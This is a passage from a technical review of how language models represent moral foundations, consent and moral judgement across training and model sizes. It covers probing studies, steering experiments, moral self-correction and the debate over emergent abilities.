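Clustering the activations of moral sentences in OLMo-2 7B without labels also failed to recover the six foundations. Agreement between the clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.03, where 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labels can find the foundations, but they aren't the main way the activations of these sentences differ.

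### Dilemmas between two foundations

Reblitz-Richardson then tested 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one of them, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Each dilemma has a matched neutral sentence, and a probe for each type gives a dilemma direction d. The question is how much of d lies in the plane of the two foundation directions involved:

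S = (d·a)² + (d·b)²

Here d is the dilemma direction, a is the first foundation's direction, and b is the part of the second foundation's direction at right angles to a, all scaled to length 1. If d·a and d·b are both 0.2, S is 0.08, so 8 per cent of the dilemma direction's squared length lies in the plane.

Averaged over layers, S was 0.091 for the dilemma's own pair of foundations and 0.039 for pairs that shared no foundation with it. A random direction would give about 0.001. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Dilemma types that shared a foundation were also more alike, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.273 at layer 13, compared with 0.196 for types that did not.

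So the model's activations reflect which foundations a dilemma involves. The paper also concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself, because most of each dilemma direction lies outside the foundations. But that remainder could reflect almost any difference between a dilemma and a neutral sentence. The paper's own analysis suggests that narrative style accounts for much of it, because dilemmas and single-foundation sentences form separate clusters until the author removes everything outside the moral directions. A better comparison would add sentences that involve care and authority without conflict, such as one about a nurse giving a painkiller because protocol requires it. These results also come from fully trained models, so they can't show whether dilemmas become readable later in training than single foundations.

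### One label, several measurements

Comparing onsets across studies is harder still, because studies use the same words for different things.

| Label | Study | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Qian and colleagues | statements with and without a stereotype |
| Fairness | Reblitz-Richardson | sentences about fairness or cheating and neutral ones |
| Harm | Maruyama and Pace | prompts about violence, drugs, fraud, privacy and so on, and ordinary instructions |
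| Harm | Reblitz-Richardson | sentences about care or harm and neutral ones |

Developmental psychologists often use "fairness" in another sense, to mean whether a child expects people to divide things equally. A model could learn stereotypes from which words occur near each other, but it has to compare two quantities to recognize an unequal division. It could therefore learn stereotypes early and recognize unequal divisions late, and neither would mark the onset of fairness as a whole.

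Two datasets built on the same theory can give different directions for the same moral foundation. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists had tested on human respondents. The care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the care direction from Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences. The cosine was 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority. Within each dataset, directions for different foundations were much more alike, with cosines of around 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions apparently depended more on the choice of sentences than on the foundation.

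The method exaggerates this because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction and a shared neutral baseline raises the cosines within a dataset. The author counts the positive alignment as a successful replication, which it is in a weak sense. But a direction that changes this much with the sentences used to find it is a poor basis for saying when a model acquires the concept of authority.

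Whether harm is a moral matter also depends on who suffers it. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins" to isolate this difference, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The danger is the same, but the first is a moral matter and the second a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on their other pairs picked out the moral twin 90 per cent of the time, so fully trained models evidently encode the difference. However, a probe that separates harmful from neutral sentences would count both twins as harm. The onset it measures would therefore reflect when a model starts to recognise danger or damage at least as much as when it starts to represent a moral concept.

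### Consent, permission and obligation

Consent changes the moral status of an act without changing the act. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes it as a gateway that gives others access to what would otherwise be protected. Driving off in a neighbour's car is theft if the neighbour refused and borrowing if the neighbour agreed. The word "agreed" is not itself moral, and it has no moral significance in "The neighbour agreed that it was raining". To represent consent, a model has to combine the act, the person affected and that person's permission. Consent should therefore appear no earlier than compositional moral encoding, which begins at about step 2,000 in OLMo-2 1B.

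A search found no studies that follow consent, permission or obligation across training checkpoints or model sizes. Liga and colleagues include pairs about consent, but their main results combine these with the other moral pairs.

The closest probing work concerns privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied four finished assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs of scenarios, such as a doctor discussing a patient's depression with a consulting specialist or at a dinner party. At the best layer, a linear probe separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing perfectly. Wording such as "dinner party" reveals the answer, so the probe's AUROC of up to 0.84 on ConfAIde, a separate privacy benchmark, is more informative. The same models revealed private information in 24 to 39 per cent of another set of ConfAIde scenarios.

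They also report that the models encode the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing independently of one another. In the recipient test, however, a classifier only has to identify which of five recipients a sentence mentions, such as a journalist or a stranger, not whether telling that person is acceptable. In the published example, the patient "has given explicit permission" in every version and only the recipient changes. Keeping the recipient fixed and varying whether permission is given or refused would test consent.

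*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) shows that consent affects models' answers. It tested eight models on cases where someone agreed to something because of a lie. Seven of them, like human respondents, attributed more consent when the lie concerned a side issue that mattered to the victim than when it concerned the essence of what the victim agreed to. Finished models can therefore reproduce a fairly subtle human pattern, but these answers don't show when the pattern formed or what supports it internally.

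*Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (2022) offers usable labels for obligation and permission. Its annotators marked what a lease requires, allows or forbids, and for whom, so a clause that binds the landlord doesn't count as an obligation of the tenant. Probes trained on such labels would have to track which party each obligation or permission applies to, which is much harder than detecting the word "must".

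*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding expressions of obligation made models more likely to classify a sentence as an obligation, on every morality dataset tested. An obligation probe would therefore need a lexical baseline, for the same reason as a harm probe. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), models use positive words of obligation less than human writers do. If word frequency determines when a model starts to represent a concept, training on a lot of model-written text should make it represent obligation later.

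### Moral rules and conventions

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) notes that people judge moral violations, such as punching a boy in the face, to be wrong everywhere, but judge breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, to be acceptable under some conditions.

The etiquette pairs of Liga and colleagues come closest to testing this distinction inside a model. When asked directly, their models could usually name the right standard. The team also tested the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters using a prompt that mentioned no standard, and estimated from the middle layers how much weight each model gave to different words. The weight on moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. These models had all completed pretraining, so the result shows that the distinction forms,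 but not whether it forms before or after the concept of harm.

A checkpoint study could borrow a criterion from developmental psychology: moral rules, unlike conventions, don't depend on authority. Wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the school permits it, but hitting is wrong even with permission. Running sentences about both kinds of act through a series of checkpoints, with and without the permission, would show when permission starts to change the model's representation of an act, and when it starts to do so only for conventions.

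## Comparing moral representations across model sizes

A search found no study that identifies the smallest language model able to represent a moral concept. Most studies that give different models the same test start at 1 billion parameters or more. The most detailed study tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no steady improvement with size.

### Pleasantness in embedding models

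One of the earlier comparisons used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether these vectors contain a measure of wellbeing. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, in which crowdworkers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they are, such as eating an apple or eating a capsule of laundry detergent.

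The method has three steps:

1. Take the last-layer vector for each scenario.
2. Run principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. It makes no use of the pleasantness rankings.
3. Keep the first 1, 10, 50 or 300 of these components, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from the difference between two scenarios which one is more pleasant.

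With one component, the regression determines little more than which end of the direction is pleasant. Even so, the leading component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 ranked 73.9 per cent of pairs correctly, close to the 74.6 per cent scored by BERT-large, an older model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the whole training set. The best result with 300 components was 81.8 per cent.

Freire and colleagues compared models of different sizes within four model families. Accuracy never fell as models got larger when they used 300 components, but it sometimes fell when they used only one, most clearly in Microsoft's DeBERTa models.

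The two results can differ because PCA ranks directions by variance, not relevance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model's vectors have a variance of 5 along pleasantness and 3 along topic, while a larger model's have 6 along pleasantness and 8 along topic. The larger model represents pleasantness more strongly, but its first component is topic. A test that uses only the first component therefore discards pleasantness, while a test that uses the first two keeps it.

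Freire and colleagues consider the 300-component trend more representative because those results varied less between prompts. Using 300 components also gave every regression the same number of inputs, even though the models' vectors had between 384 and 4,096 entries, so the larger models' scores can't be due to a classifier with more weights.

However, pleasantness is closer to sentiment than to morality. Eating detergent, for example, is unpleasant but not wrong. ETHICS also contains shortcuts. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on all five parts and found that the probes partly depended on surface features.

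### Five foundations from 7 to 70 billion parameters

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested seven base models and their post-trained versions: Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen3 (30 billion, mixture-of-experts).

The team began with scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5-mini expanded each foundation to a little over 200 scenes, which human experts reviewed. A sixth set described breaches of social norms in the same format. At each layer, the team took the activation at the last token of each scene and computed a vector for each foundation:

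v = mean(h, foundation) − mean(h, social norms)

They then scaled v to length 1. Breaches of convention are a stricter comparison than the neutral sentences or ordinary instructions used in most of the checkpoint studies, because people disapprove of breaches of convention as well as moral violations.

To test the vectors, the team used Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. Each post's score is h·v, and the separation between two groups of posts is

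W̃ = W₁ / σ

Here W₁ is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, and σ is the typical spread within a group. When the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, W̃ is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

Across the 35 combinations of base model and foundation, W̃ ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a post about the foundation outscores a comparison post about 55 per cent of the time when W̃ is 0.16 and about 69 per cent of the time when it is 0.71. Authority was the most separable foundation, with a median AUROC of 0.61 across the base models, and loyalty was the least, at 0.56. The vectors carry over from invented scenes to real posts, which is harder than labelling more invented scenes, but they would be nearly useless for classifying a single post.

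Even these scores are too high, because the paper reports, for each combination, the layer with the largest separation on the Reddit posts themselves, chosen only from layers where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of layers had the wrong sign. A direction with no moral content would also score above zero at the best of 32 layers, so the scores should be compared with those of random directions selected in the same way. The paper also describes the comparison group inconsistently, sometimes as posts without the foundation's label and sometimes as social-norm posts. If that group includes posts with no moral content, differences in topic could produce some of the separation.

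Model size made little consistent difference. The strongest base model was one of the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, with an average W̃ of 0.59. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had weaker separation and more sign flips in the middle layers. The two Llama models had similar separation, though the larger one had the wrong sign in fewer layers (25 per cent, against 33). Choosing the best layer should favour larger models, which have more layers, so it can't explain why separation didn't increase with size.

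The test measures how well a direction found in short scenes works on Reddit posts, so Qwen2.5-32B's worse result doesn't mean it represents morality less well than Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model may represent those two kinds of text more differently. Fitting probes to Reddit posts in each model would show whether the information is missing or lies along another direction. In a simpler test, Reblitz-Richardson found similar angles between the directions for the moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B and 7B.

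### Post-training compared with size

Post-training had larger effects than size, but its effects differed between model families. It increased the separation of care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and of sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation of all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B, no foundation changed by more than 0.14.

The team measured these changes at the layer where the base model had scored best. This favors the base model, because its score at that layer is partly luck, and may explain some of the decline in Qwen2.5-7B. The increases in Llama and Mistral are more credible because they occurred despite this bias.

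The clearest change was in the share of layers with the wrong sign, which post-training cut from 33 to 4 per cent in the smaller Llama and from 25 to 3 per cent in the larger. In this family, post-training improved the consistency of the directions across layers much more than a nearly ninefold increase in parameters did.

### Sparse features and steering

The team also used sparse autoencoders on four of the models. Like crosscoders, these break activations into thousands of features, but they do so for one model at a time. At each layer they examined, the team picked the ten features closest in direction to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 described these features based on web passages that activated them, and human reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of the descriptions they checked.

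Some features fit their foundation well. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, separate care features respond to physical suffering and to emotional distress. Others are puzzling. One authority feature responds to job titles containing "assistant", and one fairness feature responds to the quality of medical studies. The search found no confident match for loyalty. Because the team chose features for their similarity to the foundation vectors, the puzzling ones suggest that the vectors contain some non-moral content.

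In the steering experiments, the team added a foundation's vector to the last token's activation, at up to 20 per cent of its usual length. The models rated moral questionnaire items from 1 to 5, and the score was the average rating implied by their next-token probabilities. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for the matching foundation rose almost linearly with the steering strength.

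The effects were modest. Based on the slopes, the strongest steering raised ratings by about 0.08 points in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 0.28 in the assistant, and by about 0.03 and 0.52 in the corresponding Mistral models. In the Qwen families, however, the base models responded two to four times as strongly as the assistants. Steering along the ten sparse features combined usually had more effect than steering along the foundation vector.

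The test checks only the matching foundation, so a vector that raised all of a model's ratings would also pass. A second experiment partly addresses this. The team steered models along the difference between care and authority and measured the effect on a separate questionnaire about personal values, after subtracting each model's general tendency to rate items high or low. The ratings moved in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Answers to a single question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

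Steerability shows no clear trend with size either. In the second experiment, the slope for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) in the base Qwen2.5 models was 0.91 at 7 billion parameters, 0.12 at 14 billion and 0.58 at 32 billion. In the base Llama models it was 0.19 at 8 billion and 0.01 at 70 billion.

### Loyalty and authority nearly merge

The team measured the separation between each pair of foundations to see whether the models reflect the individualizing group (care and fairness) and the binding group of Moral Foundations Theory.

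- Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with W̃ between 0.06 and 0.27.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. The exceptions were the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.
- Sanctity stood apart from the other four in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority.

The models therefore have roughly three clusters, with care and sanctity each on their own and fairness grouped with loyalty and authority. This partly agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-2 1B, where authority and loyalty had the most similar directions at the last layer and the theory's two groups didn't appear.

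It also weakens the paper's main theoretical conclusion, that five separable foundations support pluralist theories of morality over theories based on harm alone. The team established separability by comparing each foundation with social norms. Loyalty and authority can both differ from social norms while barely differing from each other, which is close to what the pairwise test found.

### Preferences and size

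One study does report a clear improvement with size, but for preferences rather than moral concepts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. From each model's choices they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome, using the formula

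P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time.

The team then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the activations for a single outcome, and checked how well the predictions matched the model's choices. The probes' accuracy rose with model size and approached the accuracy of the utilities estimated directly from the choices.

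Some of this rise comes from larger models making more consistent choices. Small models more often preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, which no set of utilities can reproduce. Such cycles made up less than 1 per cent of cases in the largest models. A probe trained on inconsistent preferences has a noisier target, so it would do worse even if small models encoded their preferences as clearly as large ones. The result is also not direct evidence about morality, because a model with consistently selfish preferences would score well.

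### The apparent jump in Pythia

The Pythia suite is better suited to finding the smallest size at which models represent moral concepts, because its models were all trained on the same text. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fed each model about 26,000 exam questions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the largest. They used a language model to label the resulting features, then matched the labels to nine subjects.

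Fewer than 5 per cent of the features were ever active in models with up to 160 million parameters, compared with about 95 per cent at 410 million. Ethics isn't one of the nine subjects, but 13 of the 29 features listed under philosophy have labels about ethics, such as "Kantian Ethics Principles". The others include "Mathematical Problem Solving". The share of all philosophy features that were active rose by 83 percentage points between 160 million and 410 million parameters.

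This looks like a threshold, but it could be an artefact. The features belong to the 12-billion model, so the team first had to rotate each smaller model's activations X into that model's space by finding the rotation W that minimises

‖X W − X(12B)‖

One check of the fit compares the angles between questions before and after fitting. The correlation with the largest model's angles was only 0.34 for the 14-million-parameter model, and it rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, the same size at which the features appeared. The autoencoder also allows only one active feature per question, so if a small model's activations are slightly misaligned, the same few features could be selected for nearly every question, leaving the rest inactive.

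The results over training have a similar problem. In the 12-billion-parameter model, fewer than 3 per cent of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and the largest increase came between steps 30,000 and 40,000, much later than the onsets found with linguistic and moral probes. But the test looks for the finished model's directions in earlier checkpoints, and directions rotate during training, so an early checkpoint could represent ethics along other directions and still score zero. Fitting separate probes to each size and checkpoint would avoid both problems.

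### Why wider activations help a probe

Separate probes are also hard to compare across model sizes because larger models usually have longer activation vectors. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, found that linear probes for positive and negative emotion were more accurate in models with over 2,000 dimensions. They conclude that abstract concepts need a large activation space. But the probes may be more accurate only because longer vectors preserve more information about which words occurred.

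An untrained network makes this easy to see. Suppose that each word has a random vector with D entries and length 1, and that a sentence's activation is the sum of its 20 word vectors. To check for "betrayed", a probe can multiply this sum by the vector for "betrayed". The result is about 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, plus noise from the other words with a standard deviation of about √(19/D). With the boundary at 0.5, the error rates for the widths of some Pythia models would be:

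| Pythia model | Width D | Noise | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 128 | 0.39 | 10% |
| 31 million | 256 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 70 million | 512 | 0.19 | 0.5% |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.01% |

These networks are untrained, yet probes can detect whether a loaded word is present much more accurately in the wider ones. A moral probe that relies on such words would also improve with width, including on held-out sentences.

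A probe is also more flexible on a wider model. If each vector has D entries, a linear classifier can fit any labels for up to D + 1 examples, as long as the examples are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). This flexibility raises accuracy on the training sentences but not necessarily on new ones.

A comparison across sizes therefore needs an untrained network of each width as a baseline. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of components, as in the wellbeing study, would make the probes equally flexible, but a wide model's components could still encode the input words more clearly.

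### The smallest size tested

OLMo-2 1B, the model used in the transfer test on unseen constructions, is the smallest model with good evidence of compositional moral encoding. This suggests that the minimum size needed is at most 1 billion parameters. It could be lower, because no one has run the same test on a smaller model.

Liga and colleagues' smallest model also has 1 billion parameters. They looked for model components specific to moral judgement by copying the output of one attention head at a time from the better version of a pair into the worse one and measuring how much the answer changed. In each model, they took the ten heads with the clearest effect on moral pairs and compared their share of the total effect on new moral pairs with their share on pairs about non-moral norms such as etiquette. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the first share to the second averaged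 1.00 and ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 in individual models. The results showed no sign of components specific to moral judgement in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The evidence for models below 1 billion parameters is indirect. The wellbeing study includes some embedding models that small, but it tested them on pleasantness. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes models down to 270 million parameters, but it measures their answers rather than their internal representations. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked moral valence and six other concepts through 35 models, mainly to find the layers at which each concept becomes separable. *Ethics Probes*, a public collection of probes trained on ETHICS data, covers only the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

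A researcher could test directly for the smallest sufficient size by repeating the transfer test used on OLMo-2 1B on the final checkpoint of every Pythia size, with an untrained network of the same width and a word-count classifier as baselines. The repeated training runs in PolyPythias would show whether a threshold at or below 410 million parameters holds when the models are retrained. The smallest sufficient size would be the first at which the probe beats both baselines in most seeds. This result would apply only to models trained on about 300 billion tokens, since a smaller model trained for longer might pass the same test.

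## Moral judgement across model sizes and the dispute over sudden emergence

Studies of moral answers cover many more model sizes than studies of activations, because anyone with access to a model can ask it questions. The best-known claim of a size threshold also comes from studies of answers. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) reports that this capacity emerges at 22 billion parameters.

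### The threshold at 22 billion parameters

The team used "moral self-correction" narrowly, to mean that a model gives less biased answers when the prompt tells it to. They tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All were assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Each test came in three forms: the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, and the question with that instruction plus a step in which the model first writes out how it could comply.

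| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | answers questions about people when the text doesn't contain the answer | bias, from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always with it) |
| Winogender | fills in a pronoun for a worker | correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in the occupation |
| Law school admissions | says whether to admit a student to a course | difference in the probability of "yes" when only the student's race changes |

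In one BBQ question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to pick who was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

With the plain question, BBQ bias stayed near 0 until models reached 22 billion parameters, then rose abruptly to about 0.20. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the bias by about 43 per cent, and adding the written step cut it by 84 per cent. Without an instruction, the Winogender correlation was about 0.6 at every size. The instruction lowered it only in models of 22 billion parameters or more. The admissions test showed almost no effect of race until models reached 52 billion parameters. At that size, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students when asked plainly, and about 5 points more likely when told to ignore race.

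The change appears at 22 billion parameters in two of the tests and at 52 billion in the third. The BBQ result is also odd evidence of a new moral capacity, because models start to rely on stereotypes in this test only at 22 billion parameters. Smaller models had almost no bias to correct, so no correction could have shown up earlier. A score of 0 can mean that a model answers "can't be determined", or that it picks the grandfather and the grandson equally often.

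Ganguli and colleagues suggest that large models get better at following instructions and also learn normative concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. Their tests can't separate these two abilities. In another version of Winogender, they told the models to choose pronouns that matched real employment statistics, and the largest model did this almost perfectly. It followed the instruction whether that made its pronouns more stereotyped or less, which suggests that the result depended mainly on instruction-following.

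Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) soon lowered the threshold in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, which ran similar tests on seven models of 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Every model from 3.8 billion upwards improved when instructed, while the 1-billion model got no better and sometimes got worse. The two smallest couldn't answer in the required format. The 3.8-billion model was Phi-3, which Microsoft had fine-tuned for safety, and on BBQ it beat Llama-2 models up to 18 times its size. Because the models came from different developers and there were none between 1 and 3.8 billion, the new figure is not a fixed threshold, and neither was the old one. When instead asked for biased answers, the 7- and 70-billion models became less fair on every test.

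Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the model. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that repeated instructions activate moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty until its answers settle. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback.

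### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The 22-billion figure fitted an already influential idea. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' results. The paper's examples include three-digit addition, which GPT-3 could do at 13 billion parameters, and recognising toxic comments, which DeepMind's Gopher could do at 7.1 billion.

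They also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, by how performance changed with model size. The tasks closest to morality were spread throughout the list.

| Task | Change with model size |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | smooth improvement |
| Social IQa (reasoning about social situations) | near chance, then a jump |
| Moral permissibility | better than chance, but unrelated to size |
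| HHH alignment (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | no model better than chance |
| BBQ Lite, two versions | smooth improvement in one, decline in the other |

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the flat result doesn't show what current models can do. But the table makes it unlikely that moral judgement appears at a single size, since even two versions of one bias test gave opposite trends.

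Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a task requires an answer of L tokens and counts it as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

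| Probability that one token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |

At each step, the last column falls by one while the middle column more than triples. A small test exaggerates the effect. With only 20 questions, the weakest of these models would score zero more often than not, and a researcher would conclude that it lacked the ability.

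Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a fully correct answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92 per cent of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

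Few moral tests need a ten-token answer, so the multiple-choice grade matters more here. Suppose three models of increasing size give the better of two actions a probability of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.52. Their grades are 0, 0 and 1, but their squared errors, (1 − p)², fall without a jump, from 0.36 to 0.27 to 0.23. Average accuracy over a whole test rises suddenly only if many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model size. If the questions vary in difficulty, it rises gradually even with multiple-choice grading.

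Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six emergent tasks, they found that prediction error was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was still at chance. But on the three where models had to write out an answer, the error curve also bent where accuracy began to rise sharply. They also found that giving partial credit didn't remove the jumps they examined.

### Thresholds in loss and differences between runs

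Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

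On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. In symbols, with η for the threshold:

performance above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss and f(L) grows as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls smoothly as models get larger, so a threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in model size. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss, so the size threshold is lower.

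The threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option, which stayed at chance until the loss fell to 2.2. The squared error, summed over the four options, fell earlier, but they explain that this can happen without the model getting better at the task. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average error of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent has an error of 0.75 but is no better at identifying the correct one. Error can therefore halve just because a model has become less overconfident, so a smooth error curve doesn't prove that the model learned the task gradually.

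None of the 12 tests is mainly about morality. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that text and tokenizer, so it can't be used for another family of models.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks on addition, with several runs at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that could handle longer numbers than they had trained on and those that couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, but a researcher who trains only one model per size can still see a jump. For example, if the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three sizes, single runs will fail at the two smaller sizes and succeed at the largest about a third of the time, and the middle size will look too small to learn the task.

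The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5, resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and training it further on news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups. Runs of the 1.5-billion version did not, and nearly all of them reached at least the guessing rate of 25 per cent. The split remained when the researchers measured prediction error instead of accuracy, so strict scoring hadn't created it. But the failing runs scored near 0 per cent because the models had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so their low scores were partly a problem of format rather than knowledge.

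Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the process through Pythia's repeated training runs, ten at each size. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and others succeeded at widely scattered steps. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded. Within a run, the probability of the right token was close to zero at one checkpoint and high at the next, 1,000 steps later.

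They then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint had mainly failed to attend to the right words. Another of their tasks was to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Judging who wronged whom requires a similar ability, so this is the emergence result most relevant to compositional moral encoding.

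Abilities can also appear and disappear during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth between ways of responding while their scores on common benchmarks remain stable. The switching is visible even when measured by probabilities. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the rest reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

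### Which account fits moral self-correction

All-or-nothing scoring explains little of the 22-billion-parameter result. The models gave one-word or one-letter answers, so they didn't have to get a whole string of tokens right, and two of the three scores used probabilities. The third, BBQ, counts each answer as one option or another, but its bias score averages over thousands of questions.

The other accounts explain the results better. The team tested only one training run per size, so the difference between 13 and 22 billion parameters could be partly due to chance. The three tests don't confirm each other independently, because they used the same eight models. If the ability appears once a model's loss falls below a threshold, that would explain why Phi-3, a newer model, managed the task at 3.8 billion parameters, although its safety training would explain this equally well.

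A simpler possible explanation is that two gradual trends multiply into a steep one, because the amount of bias an instruction removes depends on both how biased the model is and how well it complies. Suppose that bias on the plain question is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 at three model sizes, and that the instruction removes 20, 40 and 80 per cent of it. The correction is then 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16. Bias and compliance double from one size to the next, so the correction quadruples, and in the smallest model it is small enough to look absent.

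None of these explanations requires a moral concept to form at 22 billion parameters. Probing produced good evidence of compositional moral encoding in OLMo-2 1B, a model 22 times smaller. However, the same objection about strict scoring applies to the step-like probe curves in that study, because a probe's label for each sentence is also either right or wrong.

Pythia's repeated runs could be used to test three explanations for sudden emergence directly on base models. A researcher could take pairs such as the loaf given to a hungry or a wealthy stranger, follow each with the same neutral phrase, and record how much more probable "right" is than "wrong" as the next word. If strict scoring fully explains the sudden jump, this margin will grow smoothly in every run. If random variation between runs matters, the ten runs at a given size will split into two groups. If there is a threshold in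 loss, the margin will stay at zero in every run until the loss reaches a certain value, which will be the same for all model sizes.

### A slow improvement on the Moral Machine

The broadest comparison of moral judgement across model sizes found a gradual trend. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters, on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world.

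The method has four steps:

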